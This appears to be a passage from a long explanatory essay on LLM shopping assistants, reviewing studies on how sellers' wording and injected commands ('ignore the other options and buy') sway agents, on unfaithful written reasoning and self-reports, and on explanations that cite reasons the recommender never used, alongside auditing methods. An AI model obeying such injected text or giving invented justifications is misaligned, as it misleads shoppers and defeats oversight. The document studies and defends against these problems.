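*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows why a measured influence should not be read as a fixed weight inside the model, like a weight in a formula. In the study, 17 models shopped in a simulated web store. Each model opened the pages of two similar products, took notes and put one in the basket. The researchers' software altered the pages before the model read them, for instance by adding "This product is a best seller!" under a title.

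They ran the experiment with products as the store sold them, then with pairs that had equal ratings, and finally with the same pairs at equal prices as well. The table gives the change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points, for five of the models and for 30 people who made the first set of choices.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
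|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | | 9.9 | |

For GPT-5, a lower price mattered three times as much once the ratings were equal, and the added sentence mattered most when the products were otherwise equal. Cherep and colleagues suggest that the models decide by rating first, then by price, then by any remaining difference. The second and third experiments used different product pairs from the first, which may explain part of the change. A model that applied a fixed formula would also show some of this change, since price decides more choices when ratings are tied. A figure such as "price accounts for 34% of the influence" therefore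 depends on the products tested as well as the model. In the hotel audit, ratings ranged from 3.9 to 4.7. If they had ranged only from 4.5 to 4.7, the rating would probably have counted for less.

Instructions from the user had a large effect. When the researchers told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the expert endorsement lost nearly all its influence. When they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed the endorsement almost every time and mostly ignored rating and price. This responsiveness helps shoppers get what they ask for, but it can also lead the models to neglect trade-offs. Someone who mentions a tight budget may get the cheaper product even if one that costs slightly more is much better.

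The comparison with people is tentative because the human sample was small. Only the added sentence had a statistically significant effect on people. Still, every model reacted more strongly on average than people did. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

Neither of these shopping experiments had a correct answer, but the shopping test in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. One product meets every condition in the shopper's query, and each of the others misses one. The researchers then attached a claim to a worse product, for example that it had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month. If a model switches to that product, the claim has outweighed one of the shopper's conditions.

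Such popularity claims lowered accuracy for all four large models. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 66.5% for GPT-4o, from 89.5% to 71.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 86.5% to 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper reports a drop of 24.5 points, although the accuracies it prints, 84.0% and 55.5%, differ by 28.5. A model that resists direct commands can therefore still be swayed by ordinary sales claims. A line ordering the model to ignore the other options and buy one product cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 86.5% to 40.5% but didn't reduce Gemini 3 Pro's.

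In a parallel test on job applicants, Tang and colleagues varied how much better the best candidate was. A false endorsement reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5% when the rivals missed one of three criteria, but had no harmful effect when they missed two. If the same holds for products, a seller's wording would influence the model most when the products meet the shopper's needs almost equally well, which is also when the shopper most needs advice.

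A warning in the prompt to judge quality and beware of bias reduced GPT-4o's loss due to popularity claims in the shopping test from 19.5 points to 8.5.

### Whether written reasoning reveals more

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text might give a fuller account of what influenced the choice than the final explanation does, because it comes before the choice and is often longer.

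In a preliminary check, Cherep and colleagues compared what their shopping agents wrote with the measured influences on the agents' choices. The agents wrote thoughts and notes before every action. In one printed example, the agent's notes on a headset include the added warning that the product cannot be returned. The researchers had GPT-4o read these records and mark whether each one mentioned the price, the rating, the added sentence or something else, and which of these seemed to decide the choice. The mentions matched the measured influences well.

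However, the list did not include product order, the influence missing from the hotel models' stated reasons. Order strongly affected some of these agents. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it viewed first. If its notes discussed price and ratings, they left out almost everything that drove its choices, and this check could not have revealed the omission. Cherep and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not be faithful, and they trust their experiments more.

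Writing out its reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model's choice from manipulation either. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, a similar model trained to reason at length. With the instruction to buy a product, the reasoning model's accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 8.5% for Qwen. With popularity claims, both models fell to 66.5%, the reasoning model from 87.5% and Qwen from 82.5%. A shopper who read the reasoning might discount a popularity claim, but only if the reasoning mentioned it.

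### Can a model report its own weights?

The models described so far were not asked to explain themselves precisely, but they may be able to. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can quantify its own preferences.

The researchers first had to give the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and drew five random weights between −100 and +100 for each. Macbeth's choices followed a weighted sum of the condo's five attributes, so he might strongly prefer low ceilings, for example.

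The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4o mini (July 2024 version) on 50 of each character's choices. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The examples contained only the choices, not the weights.

The rest of the experiment had three steps.

1. The models made new choices for each character. From these, the researchers estimated the weights that the models were really using, which came close to the intended ones (correlations of .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini).
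2. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. They couldn't look back at their choices.
3. The researchers compared the reported weights with the estimated ones.

The correlation was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. The reports were therefore informative but left out a lot. A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights.

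As a control, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, before fine-tuning. These models' answers correlated at only .10 and −.01 with the weights of the fine-tuned models. This rules out that the fine-tuned models' reports were guesses based on what most people like. It doesn't show that ordinary models report their own weights poorly, because the control compares one model's reports with another model's choices.

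A later experiment is more relevant to a shopping assistant, whose preferences also come from its general training. For 100 new characters with no instilled preferences, the models' reports correlated at .46 and .40 with the weights they used. These figures rose to .71 and .70 after the researchers trained the models on correct reports for the original characters. But common sense could explain some of the correlation. A model that assumes most people like quiet flats will choose quiet flats and report that quiet matters, even if it has no access to how it chose.

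Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object to a stronger reading of such results. They call a report "introspection" only if it depends on something inside the model that the input doesn't reveal, and if the model represents its own processing and is not just affected by it. They accept that the random weights deal well with the first condition. The second remains open because the fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings" along with the habit of choosing low ceilings. The model could then recall the fact without examining how it decides. Singh and colleagues, who credit Plunkett and colleagues with raising this possibility, support the objection by argument; their experiments test other claims about introspection.

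This matters to a shopper if the assistant's account of how it chooses products is separate from how it actually chooses them. Further training could then change what it recommends without changing that account.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a connection inside the network. They repeated the fine-tuning on Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested the models at intervals. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well long before it could accurately report the weights behind its choices.

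| Stage of training | Choices match intended weights | Reports match weights in use |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Step 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

The smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. For two of them, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation was negative. A shop that tests only its assistant's recommendations therefore won't find out whether the assistant's explanations are accurate.

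A network processes text in successive layers, and Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the preferences had to sit in early enough layers for the parts that produce descriptions to use them. When they removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, the more accurate version reacted five or six layers earlier than the less accurate one. They also retrained a 14-billion-parameter model whose reports had been poor, and its reports improved markedly even though only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers were allowed to change.

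They then measured which components of the network contributed to choosing and which to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of .34 in 32 fine-tuned models with accurate reports and .08 in 32 matching models with inaccurate reports. This makes it less likely that the accurate models were reporting a fact stored in components unrelated to their choices. But all the accurate models were built on the step-3,000 version and all the inaccurate ones on the step-1,000 version, so longer training could partly explain the difference. Shared components also would not satisfy Singh and colleagues' second condition, because a single stored preference could influence both the choice and the report without the model representing its own processing.

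For product advice, that last point matters less than whether the report changes when the preference changes. Shared components are a reason to expect it would, at least in models trained this way.

In these experiments, the models received a list of five attributes and only had to assign numbers to them. A shopper who asks "Why this one?" provides no such list, so the model must decide which factors to mention, and the hotel audit suggests that it will omit the order in which the products were presented. The models' reports also describe general preferences, so even an accurate report could fail to explain why one particular laptop came first.

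A shop could measure what influences the assistant's recommendations instead of relying on the model's account. It could randomly vary the order of the products and the sellers' wording in its catalogue, run each version through the assistant, and publish the measured influences beside the recommendations. For example, it might report, "In our tests, this assistant picked the first laptop on the list 5 percentage points more often than an identical one further down." The figures would describe average behaviour, and the shop would have to measure them again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

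## What users gain: understanding, confidence and checking

An accurate restatement or loss table can still be of little use to the shopper. If Cleo tells a casual gamer that it has set memory to 32 GB, the gamer could benefit in four ways, and each benefit needs its own evidence.

| Benefit | What it means for the shopper | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | She thinks the assistant has explained itself | Ask her to rate the explanation |
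| Understanding | She knows how the memory figure affects the ranking | Ask her to predict what the system will do |
| Choosing better | She ends up with a more suitable laptop | Compare her choice with a known best option |
| Catching errors | She notices that 32 GB is more than she needs | Plant a mistake and see whether she objects |

A questionnaire is enough to measure understanding. Measuring confidence and checking usually requires a task with a right answer, which is hard to set up for laptops because buyers want different things from them.

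### Restating the request

In 2024, Schott and colleagues tested restatements on 135 people in the UK, using their earlier, rule-based assistant. Participants imagined that their laptop had stopped working. The assistant asked about purpose, price, screen size, storage, memory and battery life, then recommended a single laptop. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the product page:

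- 47 people saw an ordinary page.
- 43 people saw the page with the attributes they had discussed highlighted in colour.
- 45 people saw the highlighting and a speech bubble beside each attribute. The bubble quoted their answer and gave the assistant's interpretation, for instance that "rather small and portable" had become a search for 15 inches or less.

The table shows the average ratings out of 5.

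| Question or statement | Ordinary page | Highlighting | Highlighting and restatement | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor explained why it recommended the product | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.96 | Yes |
| It showed how it considered my preferences | 3.30 | 3.42 | 4.13 | Yes |
| How easy was it to understand the recommendation? | 3.96 | 4.00 | 4.38 | Yes |
| I understood why it recommended the product | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.29 | No |
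| Confidence in the decision | 3.79 | 4.02 | 4.00 | No |
| Likelihood of buying | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.36 | No |
| The advisor helped me find a suitable product | 3.70 | 3.60 | 3.89 | No |

The restatement clearly made people feel better informed, while highlighting alone had no significant effect. The result for understanding is harder to interpret because people who saw the ordinary page already rated their own understanding at 4.00, which left little room for improvement. Participants also didn't have to predict what the assistant would have recommended for a different request, so the study can't show whether they really understood it.

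The study was also too small to rule out a useful gain in confidence. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the restatement could have changed confidence by about −0.15 to +0.57 points compared with the ordinary page. Participants who knew more about laptops were significantly more confident than those who knew less. Everyone saw only one laptop and couldn't revise the request afterwards, which probably lowered confidence and interest in buying in all three groups.

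By the researchers' count, 15% of participants said that the restatements were obvious. Most of them had given the assistant exact values. A restatement tells users something new when they ask for a "rather small" laptop, because the assistant has to choose a number, but not when they ask for 16 GB. Schott and colleagues suggest that explaining only the vague requests may be enough.

That would make the page less cluttered, but assistants can get exact values wrong too. One participant, who saw no restatement, asked for a 17-inch laptop, was recommended a 16-inch one and concluded that the assistant had misunderstood. A bubble beside the screen size would have shown whether the assistant had misread the number or read it correctly and recommended a 16-inch laptop anyway. A compact list of exact values, with full sentences only for inferred ones, would let users check both kinds.

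Papenmeier and Topp (2023), in *Ah, alright, okay!*, compared ways for a shopping chatbot to signal that it has understood a request. Rephrasing the user's input increased engagement and made the chatbot seem competent, whereas a generic "right" or "okay" did neither. These results are again about impressions, and a chatbot that confidently rephrased a request incorrectly might seem just as competent to a user who didn't read closely.

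### Personal reasons for an impersonal choice

Ratings of an explanation may depend more on how well it reads than on what it reveals. *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) provides an extreme example. One of the paper's recommenders for music and films ranked items by overall popularity and ignored the user's tastes. Explanations from a fixed template could give little more than the item's popularity, which was the true reason for the recommendation. GPT-4.1 mini also wrote explanations from several prompts, then scored every explanation, including those from the template, from 1 to 5 on persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy. The table gives the averages of the four scores for the popular items.

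| Explanation | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1.93 | 2.34 |
| Language model without information about the user | 2.53 | 3.05 |
| Language model with the user's profile and history | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| The same information, in the voice of a critic | 4.18 | 4.18 |

With the user's history, the model could connect a popular song to artists the user already liked. The connection might be real, but it had played no part in the recommendation. The template explanation named the true reason, yet the judge gave it the lowest transparency score for music, 1.01, compared with 3.52 for the explanation that used the user's history.

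The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation. The paper doesn't mention telling it how the recommender worked. Without that information, it couldn't distinguish a true reason from an invented one, and a shopper usually can't either. But the ratings came from a model judging mostly its own writing, so they don't show how many people would believe such explanations. Oshchepkov and Tommasel warn that these explanations could persuade users with reasons that don't reflect the recommendation logic.

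### What shoppers made of the penalties

Cleo's loss table at least shows numbers that the ranker used, but shoppers have to understand them. Schott and colleagues ran a usability test in which seven people thought aloud while using the later version of Cleo, and rated each problem they found from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical). Four participants had trouble with the ranking explanation. This problem was rated 3, the highest rating any problem received.

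Cleo's use of the word "penalties" for losses caused part of the trouble. One participant said that "the penalty is a negative thing" and that a higher number "points me in the wrong direction". In most product ratings a higher number is better, but in Cleo the best laptop has the lowest total. Another participant said a bar chart would be easier to read than Cleo's radar chart, which overlaid the profiles of three laptops. The same person wanted raw numbers instead of the system "inventing penalties".

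This second participant was also the one confused by a penalty for storage that nobody had requested. The table still worked in one respect, because it showed the participant a requirement that Cleo had added and that they might otherwise never have discovered.

Even so, six of the seven participants said they would use or try such a system, and the average score on a chatbot usability questionnaire was 4.36 out of 5. Participants found the ranking task the hardest of the three, but their satisfaction with it stayed high. A shop that surveyed only customer satisfaction could have missed the problem.

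Schott and colleagues propose several repairs:

- present each attribute as a match instead of a penalty;
- replace the radar chart with one that stays readable for three laptops;
- ask users to confirm or correct inferred requirements;
- show clearly that the leftmost laptop is the best match.

They haven't tested these changes yet, and the first may solve only half of the problem. Subtracting a price loss of 0.29 from 1 gives a 71% match, so a higher number now means a better match, as expected. But a shopper still wouldn't know what 71% means, and the same laptop would be a 42% match under the doubled loss of 0.58 printed in the Cleo paper. A high match score might also make an expensive laptop sound like a good buy. "£291 over your budget" avoids these problems and is the kind of raw number that one participant asked for. The exact losses could stay available to anyone who wants to check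 the ranking.

The test had seven participants, a reasonable number for finding faults in an interface but too few to estimate what share of shoppers would struggle, as four of the seven did. All participants were in the UK, and a moderator directed them to some of the features. One researcher coded the sessions with help from an AI assistant. The test didn't compare the interface with a second version or measure whether anyone chose a suitable laptop.

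### Do visible weights help people judge a model?

A much larger study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), separately measured people's understanding, decisions and ability to catch errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Like Cleo's ranker, the model added up a contribution from each attribute, such as floor area or number of bathrooms.

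Some participants saw how much weight the model gave to each attribute, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two attributes or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always predicted the same rounded price, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked people to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. People who saw the two weights of the simpler model guessed best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model guessed worst, behind even the groups that saw no weights.

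Better understanding did not lead to better decisions. People who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw no weights and were told it used eight attributes. They would have gained by following it, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate on average than the people adjusting its predictions. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model, but this didn't affect how closely they followed it.

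The result for errors is the most troubling for Cleo. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights had the information needed to spot the cause, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't see them. A repeat of the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

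Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who received a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual.

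Cleo's explanation can show twelve losses, four for each of three laptops, along with the filter results. That much detail could easily distract a shopper from a mistaken requirement. The comparison isn't exact, because Cleo shows each laptop's scores instead of general weights, and a shopper knows her own needs better than most people know Manhattan property prices. A short note above the table could still help, such as "You didn't ask for 1 TB of storage. Without this requirement, the £887 laptop would rank first."

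### Faster research and a wrong number

The apartment study used a simple statistical model, whereas *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested how people research products with a language model. In the first experiment, 90 people chose between two SUVs for a delivery business, five times in a row. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. One group used an ordinary search engine and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5.

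People who used the language model finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries and found the experience more satisfying than people who used a search engine. When the model's information was reliable, the two groups' choices were about equally accurate.

The last pair of vehicles included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to report the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the vehicle with the most space appear to have the least. People relied on the wrong figure too often. The researchers had instructed the tool to show its work, but readers can't detect a wrong input by checking the arithmetic, and the same is true of a loss table.

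A second experiment added colour highlighting to mark information that might be incorrect. People who saw it spotted substantially more errors and made more accurate decisions overall, while most other measures stayed the same. The tool is several generations old and couldn't hold a conversation, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current assistants. Drawing attention to doubtful figures is likely to stay useful for longer. Cleo could use a similar colour for inferred requirements, which are the values most likely to misrepresent the shopper.

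### Clarifying questions and faulty answers

An assistant that shows it has understood a request could also make people less watchful. No study here tests this for restatements, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it for clarifying questions. Each of the 180 participants was given three everyday decisions, from a set that included buying earbuds, choosing a car and having a smart lock installed. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the rest straight away.

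Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In the smart lock case, the lock had to be working within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it personally or hire someone. Each participant received three answers, of which one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. For example, an answer might respect the user's wish to install the lock personally but recommend one that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by checking the answer against them.

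| Outcome | Without questions | After questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an answer unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph itself | 57% | 66% | No |
| Described the fault in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Later said they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |
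| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | No |

Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. Those who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their needs better, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. The two groups' ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

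The rise from 39% to 52% could reflect a loss of vigilance, but it could also have happened because the answers matched people's preferences better after the questions, which gave them fewer reasons to ask for changes of any kind. Requests based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11% of all answers. Acceptance of the faulty paragraph is a cleaner measure because it excludes complaints about the rest of the answer, and on that measure the difference was not significant. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers also stayed about the same, at 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. People seem to have become more willing to accept answers in general, without clearly getting worse at telling good ones from bad.

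The comparison within the group that answered questions is more worrying. When the fault lay in a part of the decision that a question had covered, these participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers and described the fault in 23% of cases. When the fault lay elsewhere, they accepted 43% and described the fault in 37% of cases. Someone who has just said how she wants to install the lock may feel that the installation is settled and not check the delivery date.

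Zheng and colleagues can't say exactly why this happened. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled. The paragraph also followed the participant's own choice, whereas the part without a question followed a randomly selected option, which people may have scrutinized more. People may also have read faster because they were familiar with the topic.

A restatement might reassure people in the same way, since it too shows that the assistant has listened. But it could also have the opposite effect if it repeats the fixed requirement, because a shopper who reads "working within one week" directly above "delivery in two weeks" is more likely to notice the conflict. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have explicitly checked, and recommend extra automatic checks on the topics that the questions covered.

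### Who checks

People vary widely in how often they check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could also search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. For every question, 82 people consulted a website other than an AI tool, while 63 never did. Checking varied mainly from person to person and little between questions. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check.

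Opening additional ordinary websites to check an answer did not predict greater accuracy, but consulting another AI tool did. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. A shopper checking whether she asked for 1 TB of storage has an easier job, since she only needs to remember what she wanted.

About half of the participants received a warm version of the chatbot, which used friendly phrases and emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people using the neutral version, although their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower. Users may therefore find it easier to accept a cheerful restatement without reading it than a plain list of values.

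Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used language models to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. When users replied to a claim or recommendation they could have checked, they asked for support for the answer or disputed it 28.7% of the time. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, the rate was above 70%. The logs cover many topics besides shopping and don't show whether users checked elsewhere, so the true rate of checking can't be calculated from them.

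In the saved records, answers rarely give users something to inspect. About 32% of the answers contained language that appealed to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Some of the matches for authority language were false, and the records may lack links that users saw at the time, but the gap is large. Similarly, a shopping assistant's statement "Based on your needs, I recommend this laptop" sounds well founded but gives the shopper nothing to check, unlike a field that reads "Memory: 32 GB, added by Cleo".

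### Giving users a way to correct the record

The best reason to show inferred requirements is that only the shopper can say whether they match what she wanted. She also needs a way to change any that don't.

In the 2024 study, Schott and colleagues asked people who were unlikely to buy the recommended laptop why. About a quarter, roughly ten people, said the assistant hadn't understood their preferences. The restatement could show them the misreading, but they couldn't correct it because the conversation had ended. In Cleo, they could type "512 GB is enough" and get a new ranking. This is an improvement, though shoppers have to realise that they can change the storage figure and find the words to do it.

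People don't always act on mistakes they notice. In the clarifying questions experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the fault. Where they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, they accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing. People gave these accounts after the researchers had explained the faults, so some may have overstated what they noticed. An interface that makes correction easy could still help some people fix the faults they suspect.

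After the usability test, Schott and colleagues proposed adding sliders that update the results immediately. A shopper who doubted the 1 TB requirement could move the storage slider to 512 GB and see the £887 laptop move to first place. This would both correct the recorded requirement and show her how storage affects the ranking. Some participants had already asked for filters and sorting controls like those in online shops.

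Asking shoppers to confirm only the inferred requirements that change the top of the list would probably work better than asking about every value, because people asked to confirm everything soon learn to click "Yes" without reading. The question should also give the shopper a reason to think, as in "Do you need 1 TB? With 512 GB, you could save £404."

An experiment could test whether restatements help users catch errors. Participants would describe the laptop they want, and researchers would then add one false requirement, such as twice the storage they need. Some participants would see only the recommendations, others would also see a restatement, and a third group would see a restatement with a slider. Counting how many people removed the false requirement would measure error-catching directly, which none of the studies of restatements has done.

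Corrections can also help people who never check. If a third of casual gamers changed 32 GB to 16 GB, Cleo's developers would have good reason to change the example in the extraction prompt, and later shoppers would start with a better figure.

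## What an auditor can verify and what access it takes

A shopper who spots a wrong figure can correct her own list, but an auditor has to find out how the advisor treats all shoppers. The auditor doesn't know what each shopper really wanted, and she knows the software less well than the operator does. What she can establish depends largely on what the operator provides.

An audit of a product advisor involves at least five separate checks. Cleo's loss table helps mainly with the first.

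| Check | What the auditor does | Access she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Recomputes a ranking and compares it with the list the shopper saw | The requirements record, the catalogue as it stood at that moment, and the complete formula with weights, cut-offs and tie rule |
| Requirements | Compares records with what users wrote | Conversations and the records made from them |
| Product facts | Compares catalogue entries with manufacturers' specifications | The catalogue, or just the public product pages |
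| Design choices | Examines weights, filters, prompt examples and missing products | Code, prompts, their change history, and a list of what the shop and its rivals sell |
| Outcomes | Compares what different requests or users receive | Permission to send many test requests, or logs from many real users |

### Recomputing the order

The first check takes the least work. The ranker is deterministic, so a program can recompute every list whose inputs were kept, and the auditor doesn't need to sample. Doing this once for Cleo would also resolve the unexplained factor of two in the printed totals.

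With the formula, the record and the nine laptops on the screen, an auditor can confirm that those nine are in the right order. She needs all 3,638 entries to check whether a laptop with a lower total is missing from the list.

The auditor also needs the catalogue entries as they were when the advisor ranked the products. If a laptop cost £999 then and £1,049 when the auditor reran the ranking, a shopper's £1,000 budget would produce a price loss of about 0.05 that wasn't in the original ranking. The operator therefore has to keep old versions of the catalogue as well as the conversations. Logging conversations is optional in Cleo, and if the operator leaves it off, an auditor can recompute very little.

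### Sampling the requirements records

Somebody has to read the users' words to check whether the records match them, and nobody can read them all. Suppose an auditor draws 300 conversations at random and finds no misreading. If the true share of misread conversations is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, so she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of clean records, gives almost the same answer.

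One per cent may still be a lot, since an advisor with 100,000 conversations a month could misread almost 1,000 of them and still be consistent with this result. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean records. If the auditor finds one misreading among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The limit also applies only to users as a whole. If casual gamers make up 5% of conversations, the sample will include about 15 of their conversations, and 15 clean records only show that the rate among gamers is below about 18%. An auditor who suspects the gaming example in Cleo's prompt should draw a separate sample of gamers.

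The calculation assumes that the reader catches every misreading. If she misses one in five, the limit is 1.2% instead of 1%. She also has to decide in advance what counts as a misreading. A record of 512 GB is plainly wrong if it contradicts a shopper who wrote "1 TB", but when the record adds 32 GB for a shopper who wrote only "casual gaming", whether that is wrong is a matter of opinion. It seems best to count contradictions and additions separately and to have two people judge the same records. For the additions, the auditor could also ask some of the shoppers what they meant.

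These conversations can include sensitive information, such as a laptop buyer's disability or money trouble. An operator therefore has a legitimate reason to remove identifying details before sharing the conversations, as long as it keeps the user's stated requirements.

Checking product facts needs much less cooperation. An auditor can pick 100 of the laptops the advisor displays and compare their memory and storage with the manufacturers' data sheets. She should also check whether any errors favour particular brands. Scattered mistakes suggest carelessness, but a catalogue that overstated only one brand's memory would move that brand up the list, even though the arithmetic in every table was correct.

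### How a correct table can accompany slanted advice

An operator can favour its own interests even when every number in the loss table is correct. Suppose a shop earns £150 on laptop A (£1,291 in the worked example) and £40 on laptop B (£887).

The shop could choose weights that make storage count for enough to keep laptop A ahead, and the losses would still add up correctly. An auditor with the code could rerank real records under a range of reasonable weights and record the shop's average profit on the top-ranked laptop at each setting. If profit is highest at the weights the shop chose, the shop should explain why it chose them.

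A shop could also steer shoppers less visibly by leaving a low-margin brand out of the advisor's catalogue. If a shopper asks for that brand and no other, Cleo's clean-up code discards the value, and every laptop on her list can still earn a tick for "Meets all filters". An auditor would need the original messages to see that she had asked for the missing brand. The brand may be missing because the shop doesn't stock it, so stronger evidence of steering would be products that the shop sells but its advisor never shows.

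The operator could also map vague needs to expensive specifications. Take a casual gamer with a £1,000 budget and two laptops that differ only in price and memory:

| | £700 laptop, 16 GB | £950 laptop, 32 GB | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Casual gaming" means 16 GB | Loss 0 | Loss 0 | £700 laptop, on the tie rule |
| "Casual gaming" means 32 GB | Loss 0.5 | Loss 0 | £950 laptop |

One line in the extraction prompt raises the price of the top recommendation by £250, and the table accurately shows that the cheaper laptop has too little memory. The auditor can measure the effect by replacing 32 GB with 16 GB in all the affected records and rerunning the ranker. Nothing else changes, so the whole price difference comes from the mapping.

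None of this proves intent, since a developer may honestly believe that games need 32 GB. The change history is useful because it shows when the figure changed and sometimes why.

Without inside access, an auditor can send requests and vary their wording, as the hotel and price-equivalent audits did. She might find that adding "for casual gaming" raises the price of the first laptop recommended, but she couldn't tell whether the mapping, the weights or the catalogue was responsible. If that price has a standard deviation of £250, detecting an average difference of £25 takes roughly 1,600 requests with each wording (at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Replaying stored records is more efficient because it compares each record with itself.

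### When the table did not produce the ranking

The slanted shop still ranks products with the formula it displays, but a dishonest shop could rank them by profit and then invent a table of scores that matches that ranking.

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) show why a user can't detect this kind of lie from a single explanation. They compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells one man that the problem is his white shoes. The man can confirm that he is wearing white shoes and was refused, but not that the bouncer refuses everybody in white shoes.

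In the formal version, each input *x* has two parts. The first, x_l, contains features the operator is willing to name, and the second, x_d, contains features it wants to hide for legal or business reasons. A yes-or-no decision rule *C* is legitimate if changing x_d never changes the decision.

1. It makes the real decision, y = C(x), using all the features.
2. It constructs a substitute rule C′ that uses only x_l and gives the same answer in this case, so C′(x_l) = y.
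3. It explains C′ to the user.

Such a substitute always exists, because every rule based on x_l has an opposite that reverses all its answers. For any one person, exactly one rule in each pair gives the required answer, so half of all legitimate rules would work as substitutes. Requiring a more detailed explanation doesn't help, because the operator can describe the substitute in any amount of detail.

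An auditor can expose a false explanation by comparing several decisions. Suppose a bouncer says he turned a man away because of his shoes, then admits a second man with the same shoes and the same other admissible features. The stated rule can't be the real one. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They prove that a rule which depends on hidden features always produces at least one such pair, and that a legitimate rule produces none. An auditor who tried every possible input would therefore find the lie, but realistic systems have far too many inputs for that.

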